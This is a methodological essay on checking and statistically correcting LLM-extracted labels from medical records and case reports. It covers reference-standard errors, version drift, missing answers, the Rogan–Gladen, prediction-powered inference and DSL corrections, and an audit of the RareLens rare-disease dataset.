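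*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' errors in reading hospital records were concentrated in certain types of question. Two Claude models answered 232 questions for a national heart-procedure registry, using the records of 25 patients. Their overall accuracy was 89.6%, and two human specialists had agreed with each other on about 98% of answers. Average accuracy ranged from 96% for questions about medications and simple events to 62% for questions about the timing of events. The models were always right about diabetes and high blood pressure but gave the correct reason for the procedure 12% of the time, or for about 3 of the 25 patients.

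The overall figure was high partly because the easy questions applied to more patients. Counting every question equally lowered it to 84%. The human figure of 98% may hide a similar pattern, since the researchers did not record agreement separately for each type of question. They all work for or advise Carta Healthcare, a company that extracts this kind of data for hospitals. The sample was only 25 patients, but a sample that small doesn't explain accuracy as low as 12%.

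In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the best model had an average score of 0.81 on Dutch melanoma reports, compared with 0.76 for agreement between people. But on whether a report had been revised, the model scored only 0.30, compared with 0.59 for agreement between people.

A model may also miss more in some writing styles than in others. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested a model based on RoBERTa, which is older and much smaller than today's language models. It found 58% of the medical decisions that doctors had written in clipped, note-like phrases, but only 24% of those in the most narrative prose. The gap shrank from 34 points to 12 when partial matches counted, so many of the apparent misses were disagreements about where a passage began or ended. They also found that doctors wrote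 in a different style about patients who did not speak English. They did not measure whether the model did worse on those patients, but the difference is a good reason to check.

Many test sets are too small to compare a model's performance across patient groups. One test set in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* had one Asian and two Black participants. According to *ClinicalBench* (2026), comparisons between its groups of 26 patients or fewer were "severely underpowered". Finding no significant difference between groups this small does not show that the model works equally well for all of them.

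### When the reference standard is wrong

An agreement figure counts a case as a success even when the reviewer and the model chose the same wrong label. For example, both may take the diagnosis from "we started treatment for spinal tuberculosis" and miss the correct diagnosis later in the report. The risk is higher if the reviewer has already seen the model's answer, because of anchoring. A larger sample does not help if the same reviewers read it in the same way.

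A re-audit of MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, shows how many such errors human reviewers can miss. Each question pairs a patient's notes with a score to calculate, such as stroke risk. GPT-4 extracted the values needed, and a program computed the answer. According to *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) recomputed the answers to all 1,047 test questions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each question without showing it the original answer, and generally accepted a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. This gave them 887 new answers, 220 of which differed from the original by more than 5%. Another 66 questions had no valid answer. These two groups make up 27% of the test.

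Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the most disputed answers, usually without seeing either the original answer or Gemini's. They agreed with Gemini in 37 cases and with the original in 10. These were the worst disagreements, so the overall error rate of the original answers is certainly lower than the 80% found here. The 27% estimate still depends mostly on Gemini, which disagreed with the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

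The first check missed an error in which GPT-4 appeared to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which a reviewer could have noticed by comparing the value with the notes. It also missed two errors that checking the extracted values would not expose. In one, the program counted part of a coma score twice, so the answer was wrong even if every extracted value was right. In the other, the question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to work out the final answer independently from the source text.

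The errors also affected other models' scores. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the revised ones. Gemini produced most of the revised answers, so part of the gap could come from mistakes it shares with these models. The benchmark's developers have since released corrected versions, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses one as its main test.

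People and models can also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, the model did worst on free text and categories. The human extractor usually understood the report but sometimes entered the data incorrectly, for example by failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields. Rechecking disagreements would catch many such errors. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), which is not about medicine, 42% of GPT-4o's apparent errors in one review were the annotators' errors. The researchers note that they had not checked cases where the model and the annotators agreed.

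*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared ways of finding factual errors in medical text. First-pass annotators agreed poorly with adjudicators, including medical experts. A model used as a judge did better, but when it disagreed with the adjudicators, it had usually missed an error. If the human reviewers in a project also tend to miss errors, they and the model will agree that a faulty text is fine. A project can test whether its reviewers miss errors by planting some known ones among the cases and counting how many they catch.

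### When the report is wrong

A model can correctly extract what a report says and still record something false about the patient. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of error from extraction errors. A model read reports of CT scans of the heart's arteries and recorded how narrow each artery was on a six-point scale. For 967 of 1,077 arteries, its answer exactly matched that of radiologists who read the same reports. The weighted kappa was 0.97.

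Many patients also had invasive angiography, a more reliable test than CT, in which doctors thread a thin tube to the heart and inject dye. Weighted kappa between the angiography results and the answers extracted from the CT reports was only 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the model. For 138 arteries, the researchers had both the radiologists' reading of the CT report and an angiography result. The extracted CT finding and the angiography result disagreed about serious narrowing in 42 of these arteries, and the model had extracted the CT finding correctly in 38 of them. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the scans or the doctors who interpreted them.

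The model's uncertainty about its answer helped to identify arteries where it had misread the report, but added little to predictions of where the CT result would conflict with angiography. Low uncertainty is therefore a reason to trust that the model read the report correctly, but not that the CT result is correct.

A case report can be wrong about the patient, and a reviewer who has only the report usually can't tell. "Diagnosis stated in the report" is therefore a more accurate column name than "true diagnosis". Researchers can also record what supports the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, a culture or a genetic test, and look for later corrections and retractions. For some rare diseases, they could ask specialists to reassess a sample of cases from the original findings, though a short report may not contain enough of those findings.

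### Changes after the check

An accuracy figure applies only to the configuration and set of reports it was measured on. Zhang points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* (2026) that "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved differently, so studies that pool results under that name may be combining different models.

A newer version of a model may also be worse at a particular task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models' essay scores with human scores and found that agreement clearly changed in four of five version updates. Weighted kappa rose by 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, and fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models reviewed the same research papers with the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 54% of them, Opus 5 accepted 17% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Extracting a stated diagnosis requires less judgement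 and is probably more stable, but answers to a screening question about "adequate clinical detail" could easily shift between versions.

A model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, but in a later attempt to recreate the same setup, it did so in every run. Researchers can avoid version changes by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends for reproducible work, but they still need to keep the software and settings the same.

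Scores from the original test sample cannot reveal a later change in the model's configuration. To detect one, researchers can save 200 cases with the model's answers. They should run these cases twice at the start, to see how many answers change by chance, and can run them again during and after the main run. If two answers change between the first two runs and 20 change a month later, the configuration has probably changed, and people need to score the model's answers again.

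New reports can introduce errors even if the model stays the same. Wu and colleagues note that their process can add new case reports to MedCaseReasoning at little extra cost. The physicians' review of 100 cases did not cover those additions, which may come from new journals or follow different writing habits. Each large addition needs its own random sample for review.

The mix of conditions can also change sharply between sources. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), anaemia from blood loss appeared in 1 of 180 notes from one US hospital and 53 of 200 from another. A precision figure from one hospital would therefore not apply to the other. Part of the difference may come from the labelling, because a medical student labelled the first hospital's notes and a radiology resident labelled the second's. Having both people label some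 notes from each hospital would have shown how much of the difference came from the labelling.

### Cut-off texts and missing answers

If a program cuts off the ends of long reports and only 1% exceed the limit, a random sample of 200 will contain about two shortened reports. Reviewers who read the shortened text will miss the problem even in those two. For example, if a report mentions brucellosis only in the part that was cut, the reviewers and the model will both see only the earlier mention of tuberculosis. Reviewers should therefore read the original article. The program should also record the length of each report before and after processing, so that researchers can count the shortened ones and review a sample of them.

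Models give no usable answer for some reports. They may refuse, return an empty reply or fail on a text that is too long. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 models, all older than the current generation, on 29 conditions in 380 notes. They left about 4% of answers out of their main results for reasons like these, then recalculated the scores with every missing answer counted as an error.

| Model | Answers missing | F1 without them | F1 counting them as errors |
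|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 14B | 65.0% | 58.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.0% | 45.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.8% | 54.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

For the other 42 models, the median drop was only 0.6 points. The recalculation is deliberately harsh because it counts a missing answer as a false positive whenever the patient did not have the condition. In a real dataset, a missing answer would more often become a blank or a "no". Still, a score of 58.7% is misleading for a model that answered about a third of the questions.

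Even when few answers are missing overall, some patients can be left out entirely. GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer less than 1% of the time, but 87 of its 94 failures came from three notes that were too long for it, so those three patients had no labels for any of the 29 conditions. Patients with very long notes may well be among the sickest, so leaving them out could bias a study even if every remaining label were correct.

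Difficult cases can also drop out when human reviewers disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) excluded answers on which a model abstained or ten physicians reached no consensus. Without a consensus, there is no clear label to score a model against. But the agreement figure then describes the easier answers, while a model labelling a full dataset also has to handle the difficult ones.

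Suppose a program sends 100,000 reports to a model, 4,000 fail, and the model labels 98% of the other 96,000 correctly. Only 94,080 of the 100,000 reports, about 94%, then have a correct label. Researchers should publish the number of reports sent, answered and scored, and give accuracy both with and without the failures. They can rerun the failed reports or pass them to a person, but they need to score those answers separately, because reports the model could not process the first time are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

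## Correcting results for the labelling errors that remain

Suppose 2% of 100,000 case reports concern a certain disease, and a model correctly labels 95% of the reports that concern it and 95% of those that don't. The model finds 1,900 of the 2,000 true cases and adds 4,900 false ones. Counting its labels therefore gives 6,800 cases, more than three times the true number. Researchers can often correct such a figure without relabelling the whole collection, because they can estimate the model's error rates from the human-reviewed sample.

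### How accurate labels give wrong results

Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 20% of reports on children and 20% of reports on adults concern a rare disease. The model produces no false positives, but it misses 10% of the rare cases in children and 40% of those in adults. If the groups are the same size, its labels are 95% accurate overall, but it labels 18% of the children's reports and 12% of the adults' as rare-disease cases when the true rate is 20% in both groups.

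The same thing happens in a regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several variables at once. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them taking a new antibiotic. They also simulated three labellers who searched the patients' notes for an adverse reaction. In the simulation, the drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by 2.7, equivalent to a regression coefficient of 1.0.

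| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value. Random errors usually make an association look weaker than it is, while errors that are more common in one group can make the estimate too high or too low.

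Labelling more reports without checking them does not help. In a collection of a million reports, the model in the first example would still put the disease at 6.8% instead of the correct 2%, and the confidence interval around the wrong figure would be narrower.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The cases a model marks are the true ones it finds plus its false alarms:

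```
marked share = true share × sensitivity
             + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)
```

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

```
marked share + specificity − 1 = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

             marked share + specificity − 1
true share = ------------------------------
             sensitivity + specificity − 1
```

Suppose a model marks 30,000 of 100,000 reports as rare, and reviewers label a separate random sample of 300 from the same source.

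| | Reviewers: rare | Reviewers: not rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: rare | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Model: not rare | 10 | 194 | 204 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Sensitivity is 90/100, or 0.90, and specificity is 194/200, or 0.97.

```
true share = (0.30 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.87 = 31.0%
```

The correction is only one percentage point because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly cancel. In a collection where 5% of reports were rare, false alarms would outnumber missed cases. The same model would mark 7.35% as rare, and the formula would bring that back to 5%.

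The 31.0% is much less certain than the size of the collection suggests, since sensitivity rests on 100 reports and specificity on 200. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that takes this into account:

```
standard error = √( A / 100,000 + B / 300 ) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A = marked share × (1 − marked share)                       = 0.21
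B = true share × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)
    + (1 − true share) × specificity × (1 − specificity)    = 0.048
```

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 28.2% to 33.9%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 reviewed reports. Ten times as many unchecked labels would narrow the interval by less than 1%, while ten times as many reviewed reports would narrow it by about two thirds.

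A corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. Here the standard error is larger than the one-point correction. But without the human sample, the researchers would not know that the errors nearly cancel, and they would publish an interval of 29.7% to 30.3%.

### Where the formula breaks down

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a model that guesses. When it is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies errors in the numerator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested models as graders of other models' answers. For one grader on biology questions, the denominator was 0.094, and dividing by it multiplies errors in the numerator by more than ten.

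Even a good model's results are hard to correct when the category is rare. If 1% of reports are truly rare, the model above will mark 3.87% of them. If the review sample gives a specificity of 0.96 instead of the true 0.97, the corrected share is −0.15%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four shares corrected with it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which avoids an impossible number but does not mean that there are no cases.

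Correcting the marked share cannot help if the model marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a model marked no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

Correcting results with error rates measured in another setting is also risky. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, using a grader's error rates on one model's answers to correct the scores of both. In one case the corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Case-report researchers could make the same mistake by applying a sensitivity measured on recent English reports to older or translated ones.

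### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that takes the average of the model's labels over the whole collection and adds the average of the human label minus the model label in a random sample. It doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. With "rare" as 1 and "not rare" as 0, each of the ten missed cases in the sample above is a difference of +1, and each of the six false alarms is −1.

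```
true share = 30.0% + (10 − 6) / 300 = 30.0% + 1.3% = 31.3%
```

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30.0% | 29.7% to 30.3% |
| 300 human labels alone | 33.3% | 28.0% to 38.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 31.0% | 28.2% to 33.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 31.3% | 28.7% to 34.0% |

The human labels alone give a higher figure because the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of rare cases than the collection. The model marked 32% of the sample but only 30% of the collection, and the method adjusts for this difference. Reviewers would have to read about 1,240 reports to get an interval this narrow from human labels alone.

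Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. It also works better with poor models because it does not divide by a measure of their quality. If the model marked nothing, the estimate would be the average of the human labels.

A bad model can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. As Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain, the gain depends on how much the model's errors vary compared with the labels themselves. In the example, the variance of the human labels is 0.222 and the variance of the differences is 0.053, so the model helps a lot. A later version of the method, PPI++, adds a weight, λ (lambda), to control how much the model's labels count:

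```
estimate = human average in the sample
         + λ × (model's average in the collection − model's average in the sample)
```

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value here is about 0.89, which gives 31.6%. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), estimating λ from the data makes the result at least as precise as one based on human labels alone, if the samples are large enough.

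A model can give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out that converting these probabilities into fixed labels discards information before the correction begins. For example, reports with 55% and 99% probabilities of being rare would both be labelled "rare".

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the model, the differences are zero and the errors stay in the result.

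### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) applies the same idea to regression. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) requires researchers to know each document's probability of being selected for human review. This probability can vary between documents but must never be zero.

The researchers first use the reviewed reports to predict the human label from the model's label and other information. In the sample above, reviewers called 10 of the 204 reports that the model had marked "not rare" rare, so the prediction for such a report is 0.049. Each report in the collection then gets an adjusted outcome:

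```
not reviewed:  prediction
reviewed:      prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of review
```

If reviewers read 300 of 100,000 reports, the probability is 0.003.

| Report that the model marked "not rare" | Adjusted outcome |
|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 0.049 |
| Reviewed, and not rare | about −16 |
| Reviewed, and rare | about 317 |

These adjusted outcomes make no sense for a single patient, but their average is correct because each reviewed report stands for about 333 reports. The researchers then run their regression on the adjusted outcomes. If the model misses more rare cases in adults than in children, the large positive values will be more common among adults and will offset the false difference that the missed cases create. However, the confidence intervals can be wide because a few reports have such a large influence.

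Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested DSL on data that people had already labelled in full. One question was whether Republican legislators' tweets were less civil than Democrats'. The coefficient for incivility among Republicans was negative with human labels, but with labels from general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.5, it was positive in all ten configurations and statistically significant in eight. DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the estimate from human labels.

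Adding a single model's labels through DSL made the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. With human labels for 10% of the tweets, those labels alone gave an interval 0.25 wide. Adding the best model's labels widened it to 0.30, and adding the worst model's widened it to 0.46. Combining three models brought the width back to about 0.25, no better than the human labels alone.

Software is available for both methods. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates the packages ppi_py and dsl, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides a package for planning the size of the human-labelled sample.

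### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking* to mean wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intends them. They had 18 models relabel the data for 37 social-science tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared the results with those from human labels.

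| Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| No significant difference where human labels showed one | 32% | 59% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it does not predict how often a typical study will be wrong. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for political ideology. "Rare disease" has a firmer definition than "ideology", so the risk for case reports may be towards the lower end.

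High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some models had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a sound result either. A researcher willing to cheat could easily have obtained a false finding, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

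Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but later studies still find large effects:

- Yang and Wang had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the original human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models'. All eight found a significant benefit. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate.
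- Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate how exposed jobs are to AI. At county level, the estimated effect changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model.
- Online notes on a 2025 study by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu report that relabelling the data from 14 political-science papers changed the original conclusions 37% of the time.

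Some of these changes might also occur if a second team of people relabelled the data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies and compared their labels with those of 13 models. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts the people also disagreed on. The paper argues that a disagreement may reflect an unclear text or rule instead of a model's mistake, which is a fair objection to calling every changed conclusion an error. But similar agreement rates do not rule out bias, since a model can agree with people just as often and still make more of its mistakes in one group.

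Baumann and colleagues also compared ways to reduce false findings. Replacing some model labels with human ones, without statistical correction, left the rate of false findings at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut it to about 10%. DSL and a related method also reduced false findings, but they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) is more favourable to correction methods. It found that DSL and prediction-powered inference came closer on average to the result from full human labelling than a small set of expert labels did, although DSL was inconsistent across datasets. The two studies measured different things, and an estimate can be closer to the truth but still too uncertain to be statistically significant.

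According to Yang (2025), DSL needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labelling 5% to 10% of the collection, but a percentage is a poor guide. That range would mean 25 to 50 labels for a collection of 500 reports and 5,000 to 10,000 for one of 100,000.

### Wrong answers in a benchmark

If 8% of the reference diagnoses in a diagnostic benchmark are wrong, a perfect diagnostician will score about 92%. MedCaseReasoning may have a similar error rate, since 8% of the cases that physicians checked failed on the diagnosis, though perhaps not always because the diagnosis was wrong.

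Wrong reference answers can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model repeats the wrong diagnosis in all of the 8% of cases where the reference is wrong, and is right on 98% of the other cases. Its true accuracy is 90.2%, but it scores 98.2% and beats the perfect diagnostician, who scores 92%. On such a test, any score above 92% must include some repeated mistakes. This is a danger when a language model produced the reference answers, because models share errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite a 2021 audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets that found wrong labels in 3.3% of cases on average, enough to change which models ranked highest.

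### When to relabel, and which cases

A correction is enough when researchers want a total, an average or a comparison between large groups, and humans have reviewed a random sample of reports large enough to give a useful interval. It cannot fix individual labels, because it does not show which ones are wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers found 16 wrong labels in 300 reports, which implies about 5,300 in the whole collection. Someone who wants to read every report on a rare disease, train a model on the labels or publish them as a benchmark needs better labels.

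Relabelling at random is inefficient, since reviewers would find only about five errors in every 100 reports. They should start where errors are likely or do the most damage:

- cases on which different models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, or on which one model reports low confidence
- every case with a label so rare that a few errors would change the result
- groups in which the random sample showed many errors
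- for a benchmark, cases that several strong models "fail" with the same answer

If the 5,000 least confident labels were wrong 40% of the time, reviewing them would fix 2,000 errors, while reviewing 5,000 random reports would fix about 270. The reviewers would still miss errors in labels the model was confident about, so they should then check a new random sample.

Targeted cases alone cannot be used to correct the results, because their error rate is much higher than that of the whole collection. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) describe confidence-driven inference, which gives doubtful cases a higher chance of human review and then weights the results to compensate, as in stratified sampling. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the method kept false findings to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, though like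 DSL it missed more of the real differences.

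## Judging a published check: the RareLens rare-disease dataset

Most people who use a labelled dataset did not help check it, so they depend on what its makers published. Chen and colleagues describe the check on their rare-disease labels in three sentences, but readers can work out much more from totals elsewhere in the paper and from an earlier paper on the same project.

### How Chen and colleagues made the labels

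The RareLens team gathered 267,369 published case reports and 161,734 hospital records. To find the case reports, they searched PubMed for the name of every disease in Orphanet and kept up to 100 of the most relevant results for each. The hospital records came from two collections derived from MIMIC-IV. One covers many specialties at a single medical centre, and the other, with only 2,400 cases, covers abdominal emergencies.

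The RareLens team removed duplicates and articles not in English, then had DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judge the remaining cases. To pass, a case had to contain the essential documentation, give adequate detail, be medically plausible and offer evidence for its diagnosis. A total of 157,525 cases passed.

DeepSeek-V3 also extracted the final diagnoses, which Chen and colleagues matched to Orphanet by exact name and then by similarity. In the similarity step, GPT-5 nano checked for a match among at most three candidates per diagnosis, each with a cosine similarity above 0.8. GPT-5 then reviewed every case that still had no match, to find rare diseases recorded under incomplete or unusual names. This review could only add rare cases, so if GPT-5 nano had wrongly matched acute cholangitis to primary sclerosing cholangitis, no later step would have removed the label.

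| Task | Models | Cases used for tuning | Cases used for a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | DeepSeek-V3 | 500 | None reported |
| Labelling as rare or not rare | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sorting each case's details into fields | DeepSeek-V3 | 500 | None reported |

Screening had a much weaker check than labelling. Chen and colleagues report that they tested the screening prompts repeatedly on 500 cases and fixed the temperature at 0, but they give no measure of agreement with human reviewers. Screening and the removal of duplicates together cut 271,578 cases. If DeepSeek-V3 rejected 200,000 of those and 1% of its rejections were wrong, the dataset lost 2,000 good cases. The losses may be uneven, since a filter for medical plausibility may remove cases of some of the strangest rare diseases.

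### Eight disagreements in 1,000 cases

Human experts helped to tune the labelling procedure on 1,000 random cases. Once the procedure was final, Chen and colleagues compared AI and human judgements on another 1,000 independently sampled cases. They were right to finalise the procedure before testing it, and 1,000 cases is a large test sample for this field. The AI and human judgements agreed on 99.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.98.

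Agreement of 99.2% means the reviewers disagreed with eight labels. The exact binomial interval for the true disagreement rate is 0.35% to 1.6%, slightly wider than Wilson's. If the sample represents all 157,525 cases, reviewers would dispute between about 550 and 2,500 labels, with a best estimate of 1,260. Some of the disputed labels may be correct, and the estimate leaves out any mistakes that the reviewers and the AI shared.

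The two published figures also reveal roughly how many of the 1,000 cases were rare. Kappa depends on the agreement expected by chance, which in turn depends on how often each side answered "rare". If both sides gave that answer about equally often, then:

```
1 − expected agreement = (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − kappa)
                       = 0.008 / 0.02
                       = 0.40

2 × rare share × (1 − rare share) = 0.40
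rare share = 27.6%
```

Rare cases make up 27.2% of the full dataset, so their share of the sample looks about right. But this is a loose test, because a kappa published as 0.98 could be as low as 0.975. Allowing for rounding, rare cases could make up anywhere from 20% to 50% of the sample.

Even that range helps show where the 1,000 test cases came from. Chen and colleagues describe the test straight after GPT-5's review of the unmatched cases, so the sample could have come from the whole dataset or only from the cases GPT-5 reviewed. If it came only from the reviewed cases, and at least 20% of those were rare, GPT-5 must have added about 28,700 rare cases, or two thirds of all the rare cases in RareLens. That seems unlikely because the researchers had found the case reports by searching for Orphanet names. The sample therefore probably came from the whole dataset. A sample of only the reviewed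 cases could not have included any of GPT-5 nano's false matches.

Chen and colleagues do not report which way the eight disagreements went, and the direction matters. If the AI had labeled eight common illnesses "rare", about 2.9% of its "rare" labels would be wrong, which would mix about 1,240 common cases in with the rare ones in the full dataset. If it had missed eight rare diseases, every "rare" label would be right, but about 1,270 of the 114,689 cases that RareLens labels "not rare" would be rare.

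The AI and a human reviewer can agree that a case is rare without agreeing on the disease. If a report describes Takayasu arteritis and the AI matches it to another rare inflammation of the arteries, the label "rare" is still correct and the case counts as a success. But Chen and colleagues also use RareLens to test whether models can name the right disease, which requires an exact match. Even if reviewers had checked the exact disease, the test sample was too small to cover most of them. It contained perhaps 270 rare cases, while the dataset covers more than 7,000 rare conditions, so at least 96% of those conditions had no case in the sample.

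### The January version

Many of the same researchers wrote *RareAlert* in January 2026. It describes an earlier version of the dataset and the system they trained on it, also called RareAlert, to flag patients who may have a rare disease.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases collected | 432,811 | 429,103 |
| Inclusion criteria | 5 | 4 |
| Cases kept | 158,666 | 157,525 |
| Rare cases | 38,737 (24.4%) | 42,836 (27.2%) |
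| Cases used to tune the labelling | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate test of the labels | None described | 1,000 |
| Model trained as RareAlert | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |

In January, GPT-5 and human reviewers assessed the same 1,000 cases. The researchers revised the prompt and settings in response to the disagreements, then used the revised versions on the remaining cases. The paper gives no agreement figure, so the separate test in July is an improvement.

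The number of rare cases rose by 4,099 between the two versions, although the dataset shrank slightly. That is more than the 2,500 disputed labels at the top of the interval. Neither paper explains the increase. Some of it may come from a change in the cases, since the July criteria no longer require a report to document treatment and outcome. In January, GPT-5's review was also meant to find rare diseases that Orphanet does not list. The July paper does not mention that aim, a change that should have lowered the number of rare cases.

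The January results do not fit the January dataset. *RareAlert* reports a sensitivity of 0.778, a specificity of 0.935 and a precision of 0.818 for the system. Its researchers drew the test cases so that rare and other cases had the same proportions as in the whole dataset, which means that anyone can recalculate precision from the other two figures:

```
24.4% rare:  0.778 × 0.244 / (0.778 × 0.244 + 0.065 × 0.756) = 0.794
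27.2% rare:  0.778 × 0.272 / (0.778 × 0.272 + 0.065 × 0.728) = 0.817
```

Rounding can explain the difference between 0.817 and 0.818, but not the difference between 0.794 and 0.818. The system's accuracy of 0.892 also suggests that about 27% of the cases were rare. The published results therefore match the share of rare cases in the July dataset, even though they came out six months before it.

All ten performance figures for RareAlert are identical in the two papers, to three decimal places, even though the July model is eight times the size of the January one. The scores for six comparison models match too. Both papers give 0.668 for the Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of a two-by-two table, which appears to be a mistake because the other figures imply about 0.72. Most likely, both papers report a single set of results, from a dataset with about 27% rare cases, and *RareAlert*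 took its case counts from a different version of the dataset. That would not explain the change of model.

None of this shows that the July labels are wrong, but researchers who use the dataset should record which version they have and should not combine the case counts from one paper with the results from the other.

The precision of 0.818 also depends on how common rare diseases are in the dataset. Chen and colleagues want RareAlert to screen every patient at a first visit, and they cite an estimate that rare diseases affect 3.5% to 5.9% of people. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be between 30% and 43%.

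### Rare disease or published case report?

The labels may also correlate with where each case came from. Chen and colleagues found the case reports by searching for rare diseases, while the hospital records describe anyone who was admitted or came to the emergency department. Most of the rare cases therefore probably come from case reports, and many of the others from hospital records. Some non-rare cases probably come from case reports too, because the PubMed search would also return reports that only mentioned a rare disease. But the hospital collections were large enough to supply all 114,689 non-rare cases.

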